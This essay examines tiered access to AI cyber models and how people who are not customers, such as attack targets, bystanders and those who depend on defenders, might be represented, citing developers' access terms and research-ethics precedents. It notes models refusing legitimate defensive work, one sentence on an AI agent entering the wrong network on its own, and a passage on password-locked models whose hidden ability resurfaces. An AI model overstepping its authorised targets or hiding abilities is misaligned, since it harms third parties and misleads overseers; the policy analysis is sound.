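# Representing non-users affected by tiered access to dual-use AI capabilities

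## Tiered access and the people outside it

Tiered access means giving users of an AI system different capabilities or safeguards depending on how far the developer has vetted them. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted it for models that are good at breaking into computers. In April only about 40 organisations had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), while OpenAI was adding levels to a scheme that verified security professionals could apply to join. In schemes like this, called trusted-access programmes, the developer vets applicants and loosens safeguards for those it approves. Examples include OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

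Applicants for access to an AI capability stand to gain from it, but many of the people it could harm never apply, and most of them never learn that anyone did. They are non-users, people affected by the capability who are neither its customers nor its developers.

### Dual-use capability

A dual-use capability can serve both protection and attack. The standard example is finding software flaws. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how the company used a security model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to look for flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model found that when V8 compiled a web page's code to make it faster, it wrongly skipped a safety check on the conversion of values to whole numbers, so an undefined value could become a very large number. If the page then used that number as a position in a list, V8 could omit the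 usual check that the position lay inside the list, allowing an attacker to read or overwrite memory outside it. The model also found a second flaw that provided a way out of the sandbox, the enclosure meant to contain such damage. OpenAI's researchers validated the findings and reported them to Google, which issued a fix.

A defender proves that a browser flaw is real by writing a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to cause harm. An attacker wants the same program to use against everyone who has not yet updated their browser.

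Surveillance works the same way, with records in place of code. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court filing by two US civil-liberties groups, describes Locate X, a product to which US Special Operations Command bought access. Its users draw a shape on a map, see the tracked phones inside it, and follow one of them to wherever else it has been. Suppose an analyst draws the shape around a clinic, and one of the phones spends every night at the same address. Utility records can put a name to the address, licence-plate cameras can show where that person drives, and shopping records can add more personal details. One of the systems in *PrivacyAkinator* (2026), a study of privacy design, is a retailer's tool for predicting pregnancy from purchases. Each record reveals little on its own, but Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), warned in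 *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that AI can assemble such records into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, automatically and at massive scale. That picture could help police find an abducted child, but it could also help a man find the wife who left him.

A filter that reads only the request cannot reliably distinguish legitimate use from misuse. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it, but so might someone who wants to make a virus evade the immune system and has split that forbidden question into harmless-looking ones. The paper proposes also checking the user's identity documents, institutional affiliation or professional certificate. These checks show who is asking and why,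 but not whom the answer will be used on.

### How developers make the tiers

The simplest way to tier access is to leave the model unchanged and relax the filters around it. Anthropic did this in June 2026, when it released one underlying model under two names. The public got Claude Fable 5, in which separate AI systems called classifiers watch for risky requests and hand them to a weaker model. A small group of defenders got Claude Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic relaxes safeguards by account. In *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to a successful applicant, the company wrote that it had adjusted the safeguards on the listed accounts to allow the uses the applicant had described. OpenAI requires approved customers to turn on reduced refusals for each request where they want them.

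Filters are only one source of refusals, because the model also learns in training to decline certain requests. OpenAI tested its models on requests for advanced security work, such as chaining exploits and bypassing logins. GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model, completed 1.5% of them with the filters on and 2.0% with the filters off. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a variant trained further for security work, completed 95.0%. This is the company's own test, and it measures willingness more than skill. On one of OpenAI's tests of finding and reporting flaws, the general model did better than the specialised one. Even so, for the most dangerous requests, who gets GPT-5.6-Cyber matters far more to non-users than who gets the general model without filters.

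Both methods leave the ability inside the public model, where a clever enough attacker may get at it. Researchers have tried locking it with a password, training the model to imitate a weaker one whenever the password is missing from the prompt, but a small number of demonstrations is enough to bring the locked ability back, according to the survey in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026). The more ambitious answer is to keep the ability in a separate part of the network from the start. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add small modules to each layer of a language model, one for each sensitive subject. When the training text is about cybersecurity, the cybersecurity module always learns from it, and the shared part of the network learns from it only some of the time (half the time, in their main experiment). The output of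 a layer is then

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $h_{\text{in}}$ is what enters the layer, $E_1$ is the shared part, which is always on, and every other $E_i$ is a module. Each $m_i$ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Serving a customer means choosing the $m$'s, so a model with four modules can offer sixteen combinations from a single training run.

Roland and colleagues tested this on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. With a module off, the model performed about as badly on that subject as one that had never seen the texts, and training the whole set took a fifth of the resources that training separate models would have. But a model can still have considerable ability on a topic that is switched off. They score a model by how far through ordinary training a standard model is when it performs equally well.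 In a smaller trial on children's stories, a topic scored 0.99 when left on and 0.61 when switched off. A model that had never seen the topic scored 0.65, because much general language skill carries over. Their largest model had 5 billion parameters, and they do not know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also warn that some capabilities may be too entangled to separate. This is a serious worry for cybersecurity, because finding flaws and writing sound code draw on much of the same knowledge.

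*Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) applies a similar idea to existing models. The system uses a trusted record of the user's permissions to select the public or private modules before the request reaches either, so here too the selection depends on a fact about the user.

### One grant of access, followed to the end

A grant of access has four links: the developer, the customer, the act, and the person the act affects. Anthropic's programme allows a security firm, with separate approval, to use the restricted capabilities on a client's behalf, provided the firm's own staff run the model and the client receives only finished work. Suppose a hospital group hires such a firm for a penetration test, a simulated break-in to find security weaknesses. Anthropic is the first link and the firm is the second. The third is a tester running an exploit that crashes the appointment server. The fourth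 is a patient who arrives the next day for a scan that nobody can find in the system.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defines a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a practice borrowed from finance, as verifying a client's identity and intent before granting access to a sensitive service. The check covers only the second link. In this case it was finished before the hospital had hired anyone, and it may have been entirely accurate, since the firm is real, competent and honest, but the patient still missed the scan. Anthropic has other measures that extend to what the firm does with its access, such as keeping data to monitor for misuse and requiring some applicants to confirm that someone with authority over the system approved each test. Here that person is the hospital's manager, and the patient is one link further on.

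OpenAI lets approved partners bring its cyber models into security products and client work, which adds another company between the vetting and any harm.

### Three kinds of non-user

A target is a non-user against whom a customer deliberately uses the capability, lawfully or not. The person whose phone the analyst tracked home from the clinic is a target. The hospital group is also a target, strictly speaking, even though it requested the test and signed for it.

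Some targets deserve to be targeted. A ransomware gang locks up other people's files and demands money for the key, so it has no claim to be spared if police with a warrant use an AI model to get into its server. It still has a claim to due process. The police must have legal authority and evidence and stay within the warrant, and the gang's members must be able to contest the search later before someone who did not carry it out. Due process matters partly because suspects still have rights, and partly because it guards against error. Criminals often work through machines they have hijacked, so the server the police trace may belong to another victim.

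An incidentally affected person is a non-user harmed or burdened by a use that was not aimed at them. Examples include the patient with the missing scan and everyone else whose phone was inside the shape on the map. This group can be very large. ACLU and CDT point out that US surveillance directed at people abroad also captures vast quantities of Americans' communications, because their data routinely travels through other countries. Scott, of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, warns that the government wants to use AI to analyse such "incidental" collection together with records bought from data brokers. It is disputed whether the people in those records count as under surveillance. A piece in Just Security contends that official assurances against mass domestic surveillance tacitly exclude purchased records from the definition.

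The third kind of non-user is a dependent person, whose safety rests on a defender that may or may not be given access. Dependent people are easy to overlook because the harm to them comes from a refusal. If a small water utility has one security engineer and a developer denies her access, the households on the network are worse protected and will never know why. Refusals of legitimate work are common enough to matter. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been running into high refusal rates across the leading models. Wybitul adds that requiring certificates that aren't available in every country could shut out legitimate researchers, which would also harm the people who rely on them.

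These interests can conflict. Stricter vetting protects targets from abusive customers, but it also delays the defenders other people depend on. Telling a target about an investigation respects that person's rights but may ruin the investigation and harm the next victims. Monitoring can catch a customer who attacks the wrong system, but if a security test of a hospital pulls patient files into the model's traffic, the developer may end up storing them. The same person can even have conflicting interests. The patient who lost her appointment when the test crashed the scheduling system also depends on that test, because a real attacker would have done more damage.

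### What "representing" them can mean

Medical and behavioural research has dealt with a related problem for decades, in the United States mainly through the institutional review board (IRB), a committee, often at a university or hospital, that must approve most federally funded or regulated research on people before it starts. An IRB has at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution, and it can require changes to a study or reject it. It protects research subjects, roughly the living people whom researchers treat, test or question, or whose identifiable private information or samples they use. People whom a study endangers but who don't meet that definition are non-subjects, and the rules protect them much less. If a study poses only minimal risk, meaning that the harm or discomfort it might cause is no more likely and no greater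 than that of daily life or routine physical or psychological examinations, the board can use a quicker review and, under further conditions, let researchers proceed without the subject's consent. Like a KYC check, IRB review happens in advance, but it considers the people being studied as well as the applicant.

Anyone designing an access programme to do the same would have to decide what representing non-users means, since the word can mean four different things. The first is counting their interests. Somebody at the developer writes down that a crashed appointment server would make patients miss their scans, and weighs that before approving the firm. This requires no contact with patients, so it works even for people who cannot be found or told, but it depends on how well the person doing the counting guesses their interests.

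Another approach is to ask people for their views. A hospital's patient council might say that a leaked psychiatric record is far worse than a lost appointment, whereas the developer's staff could have ranked the two the other way round. When the group is large, this becomes community consultation, which seeks some members' views before a decision but gives them no veto. Consultation does not help with a target who must not know they are being targeted.

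A proxy advocate can speak for that target. This is a person appointed to argue for people who cannot be present or cannot be told, much as a court may appoint a guardian to speak for a child. The advocate can challenge the evidence that the server belongs to the gang, or ask why the search has to cover a whole month of records. The advocate has to work out what to argue without consulting the target.

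Finally, representation can mean power over the decision, through a vote, a veto or a right to have the grant suspended. Only this kind binds the developer, which could otherwise count people's interests, hear their views and listen to their advocate, and still approve the application. It also suits the fewest people. A ransomware gang would veto access that helped its targets defend themselves, and patients at one hospital could use a veto to delay a test that patients at ten others depend on.

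## What access programmes ask about people other than the customer

OpenAI's programme began in February 2026 as a pilot, described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). It now runs as Daybreak, with a Blue tier intended for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches, and a Red tier intended for writing exploits and attacking systems with permission. Anthropic rebuilt its Cyber Verification Program in October 2026. In both programmes, outsiders appear mainly as the owners of computer systems, who can give or refuse permission for a test. Someone who owns no system, like the patient with the missing scan, hardly appears.

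### OpenAI's terms, clause by clause

A company applying to OpenAI fills in a form about its organisation, its contact person, its existing relationship with OpenAI and how it plans to benefit from access. It also accepts an addendum to its contract. In August 2026 the addendum had six clauses, with three extra terms for government work.

The opening clause requires the customer to answer truthfully and to report any material change. It concerns nobody else.

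OpenAI's addendum protects people other than the customer by limiting the approved uses. OpenAI grants access only for legitimate, defensive and authorised security purposes, and excludes uses that "may cause harm, disruption, or unauthorized access". This is the widest protection in the addendum, because it applies no matter who suffers the harm. Taken literally, it would prohibit any penetration test of a live server, including the one that crashed the hospital's appointment system, because any such test may disrupt the server. Yet in the same clause OpenAI lists real-world security testing as something it wants to enable. In practice, the customer decides during the test how much disruption is acceptable, and for whom, and OpenAI decides afterwards if it finds out.

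The addendum then forbids "cyber abuse". The August definition listed techniques, including stealing passwords, copying data out of a network and knocking services offline. It exempted authorised testing and research that did not enable real-world harm, help abusers or target live systems without authorisation. By late November, OpenAI's help page defined cyber abuse more briefly as compromising the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information system. This includes dual-use work by someone who has malicious intent, lacks proper authorisation or exceeds the authorisation they have. The last condition is useful to targets because testers sometimes stray from the agreed server to a neighbouring one.

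Both definitions protect people only by protecting systems. An analyst who feeds lawfully purchased location records into the model compromises no information system, even if the result is a stranger's home address. OpenAI's *Usage policies* of October 2025 address that case separately, by forbidding monitoring or profiling that compromises other people's privacy.

The rules on credentials also indirectly help non-users. Only the customer's own staff who need the access may use it. The customer may not share or resell it without OpenAI's written consent, because the additional users would not have been vetted. The customer is responsible for everything that happens through its credentials, presumably including an AI agent entering the wrong network on its own. If the customer suspects misuse, it must tell OpenAI immediately, but the addendum does not require it to tell the person affected.

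OpenAI can also suspend or end access, demand more documents or add conditions, all at its sole discretion. The clause's stated purpose is to preserve the safety, security and integrity of OpenAI's services or its business. An attack on a hospital using an OpenAI model would be very bad for that business, so the company would probably act. But the clause gives the hospital no right to make OpenAI act, or to learn whether it did.

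### The liability clause

The addendum ends with an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover another's losses. If someone uses a customer's credentials in breach of the addendum and OpenAI owes money to a third party as a result, the customer must pay that money and OpenAI's reasonable legal fees. The limits on the customer's liability in its main contract don't apply.

Suppose a tester at an approved firm mistypes an address and runs an exploit against a dentist's server instead of the client's. The dentist loses a week of bookings. If she sues OpenAI and wins, OpenAI pays her and the firm reimburses OpenAI. Her right to the money comes from a court applying some other law. On its face, the indemnity gives her no claim against anyone and only protects OpenAI by passing the cost to the firm. If she has no claim under other law, can't afford to bring one or never discovers which model wrote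 the exploit, the indemnity produces no payment.

It also applies only to a breach. The hospital's tester had permission and stayed within it, so unless the crash itself counts as a forbidden disruption, there is no breach and the clause does not cover the patient's lost appointment. The clause is even further from covering the households served by a water utility that OpenAI turned down, because nobody used any credentials.

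The indemnity clause gives customers a reason to be careful, since a firm with uncapped liability will double-check addresses. But this incentive exists only if injured people can sue OpenAI, and it is weaker for governments, because agencies legally barred from accepting the indemnity are exempt from it.

For copyright, OpenAI instead makes the promise to the customer. Its *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, cover API customers (businesses that connect their own software to the model) against claims that the model's output infringes someone's intellectual property, with some exceptions. The difference is logical because OpenAI chooses what its models learn from but not whom a customer attacks. Still, OpenAI has already accepted some responsibility for what its models do to third parties who hold intellectual property rights.

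### The extra terms for governments

The three additional terms apply to OpenAI's Government Trusted Access for Cyber. Its users may do only lawful, authorised defensive work that supports an approved government mission, a government environment or infrastructure that a government has validated as protected. Contractors may use the access only within that scope. OpenAI rules out offensive operations, phishing, sabotage, copying data out of systems and several other kinds of attack.

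On paper, the programme's ban on offensive operations protects targets better than the commercial terms do, because it has no exception for agencies with legal authority to carry them out. Police with a warrant for a ransomware gang's server would probably have to use another tool to break in. The programme's terms give much less protection to people whose records an agency already holds, because analysing those records need not involve an attack.

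Under a policy OpenAI introduced in September, every verified American federal, state, local or tribal government entity will get Daybreak Blue, the lower tier, and can request Red (OpenAI, *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, 2026). This is good for people who depend on a county hospital or a city water department. But eligibility then depends on whether the applicant really is a government body, and a body can pass that test however it treats the people it governs.

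### Proving who is at the keyboard

OpenAI checks individuals through Persona, an identity-verification company. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes a government ID check, know-your-customer checks and signals such as device health. Individuals must also sign in with a passkey stored on a physical security key. OpenAI first set the deadline for this requirement as 1 September 2026, but its later help page gave existing users until 1 October.

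The ID check ties a real person to the account, and the key makes it much harder for a thief to take the account over. Both measures benefit non-users. Someone who steals a Daybreak account has already committed a crime, and the theft gives them a model that refuses fewer requests.

Organisations go through a "Know Your Business" check, the corporate equivalent. OpenAI may ask for a registered name, an address, an official number and an accurate account of what the organisation does or intends to do with the model. OpenAI then runs its own eligibility and suitability checks, according to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Red customers must use single sign-on, and by default GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialised model, accepts API requests only from network addresses on an approved list. These are sensible precautions against a leak, but they concern where requests come from rather than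 the non-users those requests may affect.

One of OpenAI's criteria, the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem, does concern people other than the applicant. It would favour someone who maintains widely used free software over someone protecting a single website. This is a rough measure of how many people depend on the applicant's work, although the help page gives no method for counting them.

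### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic introduced its three tiers on 6 October 2026. Defense Access covers responding to break-ins, analysing malware and confirming that reported flaws are real. Individuals and organisations can apply, there is no default limit on users, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access allows penetration testing and exploit development. (A red team attacks a system with permission to find its weaknesses.) Only organisations can apply, with up to 75 users each, and Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, though high demand has slowed reviews. Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Each organisation can have up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews every applicant in depth together with the US government. Members of Project Glasswing, an earlier Anthropic scheme, moved into this tier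 without needing new approval for current models.

Higher tiers require more evidence, nearly all of it about competence and security. A Red Team applicant must attest to background checks on staff, phishing-resistant logins and controls on outgoing network traffic. An established penetration-testing firm also needs one credential in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or recent credit for discovering a published flaw. A smaller firm without such a credential needs at least two certified testers, a year-old business registration, public information about its services, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference.

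Anthropic requires in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority approved each test. It does not list that confirmation among its requirements for penetration-testing firms, which must show that they are genuine companies. This is odd because those firms test other people's machines, while the red teams test their own employer's.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* narrows this gap by forbidding every customer to look for or exploit flaws without the system owner's authorisation. An October version of Anthropic's programme page also limited client work to code and systems that the client owns or operates. The firm must follow these rules, but Anthropic tells only Specialized Access applicants that they must show they have authority to test the kind of system in question.

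The same October version gave reasons why an applicant might fail. Anthropic was more cautious about organisations that mainly served military, intelligence or police customers, because they might pass the capability on or repurpose it. It also considered the risk that someone could compel access. The current page no longer carries this list. These reasons concerned where the capability might end up, which is more closely related to its targets than the applicant's credentials are, but they were still about customers.

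Anthropic still vets customers who get Claude through Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. On Google's Agent Platform, customers must also accept a safety addendum and turn on data sharing with Anthropic.

### What stays forbidden, and who watches

For incidentally affected people, the most valuable part of Anthropic's programme may be a short list of activities it prohibits in every tier. The list includes mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), damage in the physical world, extortion and election interference. Anthropic makes no exception when a system's owner consents. On the plain wording, a hospital cannot authorise a denial-of-service attack on its own appointment server, even to test whether the server would survive. The ban therefore protects patients, who have not agreed to such a test, without anyone having to consult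 them.

Anthropic's data retention covers everyone in the programme, and by default people review the warnings its automated systems raise. However, organisations that already have an exemption for its most capable models can use the programme for internal work with no retention. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. This may suit a hospital, which has good reason not to send patient files elsewhere, but it could make it harder to reconstruct what happened if something goes wrong. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* that OpenAI may limit its more permissive models where it can see less of the user or the purpose, such as under no-retention settings.

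Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, which may limit the harm to people who depend on them.

Outside cybersecurity, Anthropic's rules include duties to non-users. A landlord who uses Claude to help decide on a rental application must, in most cases, have a qualified person review the recommendation, and must tell the applicant that AI was involved. The same applies to loans, hiring, insurance and medical advice. Customers who connect Claude to machinery that acts without human approval should first consider the possible effects on individuals, groups or populations. Penetration testing is not on the list, so nobody has to tell a tenant that an AI used in a test broke into her landlord's server and opened her bank details.

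### What each check reveals

The table puts the two programmes together.

| Check | What the developer learns about the customer | What the developer learns about the people affected |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: ID document, possibly a selfie, hardware key | A real person holds the account, and a thief will find it hard to use | Nothing |
| Employer: registration number, business check, certificates | The organisation exists and does security work | Only what its line of business implies, such as households behind a water utility |
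| Stated use: description of the work | What the customer intends, or is willing to write down | At most a broad class of target, such as "our clients' networks" |
| Authorisation: a declaration, or evidence in Specialized Access | The customer accepts that it needs permission | If the declaration is true, the owner agreed. Nothing about people who use the system or whose records it holds |
| Monitoring: retained data, automated warnings, human review | What the customer actually asks the model to do | Traces, such as a server's address or a patient file in the traffic, but rarely whether anyone consented |
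| Revocation: suspension or removal | Whether it still deserves access | Nothing new, though it may spare the next target |

Monitoring is the only check that regularly shows the developer information about non-users, and it does so incidentally. For example, a reviewer may come across a patient's file while assessing the customer.

### The case for leaving it there

Both companies could reply that the owner's permission already gives non-users most of the protection they need. Permission distinguishes a security test from an attack, and the owner usually wants what the people who depend on the system want. The hospital would not want to lose its appointment server, and it knows far better than Anthropic or OpenAI which machines its patients can do without. This is right for most routine tests, and a developer that second-guessed the hospital would probably make worse decisions.

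The other argument is speed. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, describes a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen protections before advanced attacking tools spread widely. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws in one popular operating-system kernel (the core program that controls the machine) that could give an attacker extra privileges. Everyone who uses that system depends on defenders fixing these flaws before criminals find them.

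Refusals have already hurt defenders. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* quotes Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, who noted that responders at the AI company Hugging Face had been unable to use frontier models during a security incident. Goller saw Daybreak Blue as the fix, but also argued that the controls that matter lie in the customer's own infrastructure, where the customer can see what an AI agent is doing and isolate it from other systems. If so, a well-built test environment would do more for bystanders than a longer application form. OpenAI recommends such environments. It also strongly encourages, but doesn't require, customers of its Codex coding agent to use a mode that reviews risky actions before they run.

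OpenAI also has a more principled objection. According to Tarre, the company thinks it is neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and prefers to rely on verification, trust signals and accountability. If it asked applicants whom their work might hurt, it would have to judge the answers, and so decide whose safety comes first.

OpenAI already makes decisions about whose safety comes first. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (September 2026), it committed a billion dollars to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. That decision is defensible. But if the company can consider the people who depend on those services when it allocates subsidies, it is hard to see why it can't also consider potential targets when it decides who gets access to exploits.

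The speed argument is strong for Blue and Defense Access, which have many applicants and where the work is mostly repair. It is much weaker at the top, where reviews take weeks, each organisation has a limited number of seats, and the work consists of attacks. One more question there would add little to the wait. OpenAI also concedes in its current application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that its checks will not prevent all misuse.

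### Who confirms that the owner said yes

In most cases, the customer is the one who confirms that it has authority to test a system. OpenAI requires applicants to attest that the form is accurate and that the person submitting it may sign for the company, but this attestation doesn't cover authority over the system under test. Apart from the Specialized tier, Anthropic relies on a declaration or on the general rule in its policy. Neither company's published procedure includes contacting the system's owner.

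Monitoring can't establish whether a system's owner agreed to a test, because an exploit looks the same in a transcript either way. A customer can falsely write that the client has approved the test, or can be honestly mistaken about the owner's consent, for example if the client's manager signed for a server that belongs to a supplier.

Anthropic already requires customers who come through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud to prove that they administer their cloud account by running a set-up command in it. A programme could require similar proof for the target system. Its owner would have to run a command, or place a code where only an administrator could, before the permissive model would work on it. This would have caught the tester who mistyped the dentist's address. But old industrial equipment may not be able to run the command, independent researchers often work under a company's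 standing public invitation to look for flaws, and an administrator's password doesn't prove that its holder has the right to consent. For paid attacks on a client's live systems, the programme could still check control instead of relying on the customer's promise.

### Whether the owner can consent for everyone else

A hospital can authorise a simulated attack on its own server, but it is less clear that it can consent on behalf of the 50,000 people whose records might be stored there. OpenAI's help page lists data alongside systems and networks as something a customer may own, operate or have explicit authorisation to test, which treats the records much like the machine that stores them. Anthropic's policy forbids gaining access "without permission" to private information such as health data, but does not specify whose permission is needed.

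If the hospital's permission is enough, the rule adds nothing to what the hospital has already signed. But requiring every patient to agree would prevent testers from ever opening a live medical database, leaving its weaknesses undiscovered until a criminal found them.

A middle option needs only the hospital's consent. The hospital adds a few invented patients to the database, and the tester proves that the attack works by retrieving one of their records, then stops. A programme could require this for tests of any system that holds personal records. It would not work for incident response, where investigators may have to open real files to find out what an intruder took. It also would not protect real patients if the test crashed the system.

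### Whether an outsider can report misuse

OpenAI links to a misuse form from its *Usage policies*, and Anthropic gives an email address and a feedback button for reporting outputs that seem inaccurate, biased or harmful. But the target of an attack never sees the model's outputs, only their effects, such as a server that has stopped working.

The harder problem is knowing whom to tell. The dentist's technician might find the exploit in the server's logs, along with the network address it came from, but the logs may not show that an AI model wrote it, or whose model it was. A programme could require customers to put a reference number in their test traffic, so that anyone who found it could pass it to the developer. That would spoil exercises that test whether a security team notices an intruder, and criminals would leave the number out or forge it, but it would help with honest mistakes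 like the mistyped address. Without a reference number, the dentist has to write to every AI company and hope that one of them recognises the attack.

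## What research ethics says is owed to people who did not agree to take part

Research ethicists have argued for decades about what is owed to people whom a study affects without asking them. In the United States, the argument is usually about who counts as a subject under the Common Rule, the federal rules on research. Someone just outside the definition may get very little protection, even if the study endangers them more than it endangers the subjects.

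### The father and the maintainers

In the summer of 1998, a man opened a questionnaire that Virginia Commonwealth University had mailed to his daughter, who belonged to a long-running study of twins. Some questions asked for potentially sensitive details about her twin and her parents, such as the parents' physical characteristics and mental health, according to *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021), the record of a workshop run by the federal Office for Human Research Protections. The father complained that the university was in effect studying the whole family after asking only one of them. Regulators agreed, found the university's response inadequate and suspended all its research on people. *Secondary subjects still need IRB consideration* (2003) reports that the suspension affected more than a thousand studies and that the last restrictions stayed in place until spring 2001.

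The regulators had treated the father as a secondary subject, meaning someone whose private information researchers obtain from another person. Many specialists thought he was not a subject at all. Dale Hammerschmidt, who ran research ethics training at the University of Minnesota, reported their argument that the questionnaire collected only hearsay. He also noted that under the regulators' view, a study of one boy might need consent from his whole family, or a formal decision to waive it, because a medical history often identifies close relatives and a sick child's DNA can reveal which of his siblings carry the disease. Cynthia Dunn, a consultant who had worked at an IRB, said there were no fixed rules and that the same board could decide the same issue differently on different days.

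In January 2002, NHRPAC, a federal advisory committee, concluded in its *Clarification of the Status of Third Parties When Referenced by Human Subjects* that mentioning a relative in a study's records does not by itself make the relative a subject. The IRB has to decide whether the information is private and the person identifiable. It should consider how much information the researchers collect, how sensitive it is, whether they can record it without identifying the relative, and how making the relative a subject would affect the original subject. Requiring every relative's consent would let a father stop his adult daughter from describing her own childhood.

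After the Virginia case, Hammerschmidt's university began making a formal finding every time it waived consent. This did not help the people affected by a 2020 study there, because the university's IRB decided that the study had no human subjects.

Two Minnesota computer scientists, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, wanted to know whether someone could get a security flaw into Linux by disguising it as a small repair. Linux is free software, and anyone may propose changes to it, called patches, which developers known as maintainers review. The researchers sent the first deceptive patches under false identities. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board dated these patches to August 2020 in a report that Machek (2021) quoted on the kernel's mailing list. Three of the researchers' patches contained flaws. The maintainers rejected all three, though not necessarily because they had spotted the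 flaws.

No ethics board had seen the experiment at that point. According to a statement from IEEE S&P (2021), a leading security conference, four reviewers rated the paper among the top 5% of submissions. One of them briefly mentioned a possible ethical problem, but nobody took it up, and the conference accepted the paper. When the researchers posted the abstract on Twitter in November 2020, several people objected that they had experimented on the maintainers. The conference's chairs asked the researchers to consult their IRB only after these objections. The IRB determined that the study was not human-subjects research and so was outside its jurisdiction, and the conference kept the paper.

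The matter came up again in April 2021, when another project by the same group angered Linux developers. The developers banned the university from contributing, and Heimdahl and Terveen (2021) announced in *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* that the computer science department had suspended the research. The conference's full programme committee then read the IRB documents and found that the researchers had described the experiment to the board in too little detail. The committee was planning a vote on retraction when the researchers withdrew the paper.

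The board had some grounds for its decision, since the study was about a reviewing process and a maintainer's reply to a patch concerns the code. The programme committee could not agree on whether the maintainers were subjects. But the researchers deceived the maintainers and never debriefed them. They also risked putting a flaw into software that other people rely on. Those people were even less likely to count as subjects, because the researchers collected nothing about them.

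In *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), the researchers apologised and explained that they had not asked permission because the maintainers would then have watched for the bad patches. This is a real difficulty, and police or security testers could give the same reason for not warning a target. The programme committee replied that the researchers could have used a simulated open-source project, which would have produced equal or better science with much less potential for harm.

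### The Menlo Report

The committee reached its verdict using the Menlo Report of 2012, which adapts research ethics to computing. The Menlo Report was modelled on the Belmont Report of 1979, the founding statement of US research ethics, which is based on respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice. *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, traces the Menlo Report to a 2009 dispute among network researchers about whether a researcher could ethically infiltrate a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

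The Menlo Report also covers "secondary stakeholders", people who are not the direct subjects of research but may have a right to autonomy. It asks researchers to work out how users depend on the many organisations that provide computer services, weigh probable harm against probable benefit, and account for the result in their method. In the Linux case, the programme committee remained divided about whether the maintainers were subjects, but it had no doubt that the researchers had violated the autonomy of secondary stakeholders.

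For someone designing an access programme, this is a better starting point than the Common Rule. A reviewer who starts by asking who relies on the hospital's server will find the patient with the missing scan, whom they would miss if they started by looking for research subjects, customers or the server's owner.

However, the Menlo Report has depended on universities and conferences to apply it. After the Linux study, security conferences set up ethics committees, and some began to require a discussion of ethics in every paper. USENIX Security's requirement for 2025 surprised many authors, and over 20% of papers in the first round were rejected, mainly because they lacked ethics sections. Hantke and colleagues also interviewed 20 members of the field, several of whom warned that too much regulation encourages box-ticking, such as having a language model write the ethics section. If an AI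 company adds "Whom could this work harm?" to its application form, many applicants will probably have the company's own model write the answer. The company will learn more by asking about the specific job, such as what the tester will do if the appointment server stops responding.

### What an American review board must consider

The Common Rule's criteria for approving a study mention risks only to subjects. Elsewhere, the regulations require IRBs to consider risks to fetuses and newborns when the research involves pregnant women, and require institutions to have procedures for reporting unexpected problems that endanger "subjects or others". Under the approval criteria, an IRB should also disregard the "possible long-range effects" of applying a study's findings, such as a change in public policy, an exclusion that matters a great deal for AI.

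SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) tries to fill the gap. SACHRP is a committee that advises the US Secretary of Health and Human Services on research ethics. The paper's examples of non-subjects include relatives who could catch a live virus from someone in a vaccine study, and visitors to a student residence where researchers are testing recycled water. It also cites the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed men with syphilis and left them untreated. From 1975 the government paid reparations to twenty-two wives, seventeen children and two grandchildren who had not been subjects but had probably caught the disease as a result of the study.

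The US Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP) recommends that institutional review boards (IRBs) identify risks to non-subjects and try to minimise them. It gives most weight to people who may not know they are exposed and so cannot protect themselves, such as the sexual partner of a man testing an experimental contraceptive. The IRB may decide to inform these people, or may decide that telling them would be impracticable or harm the subject.

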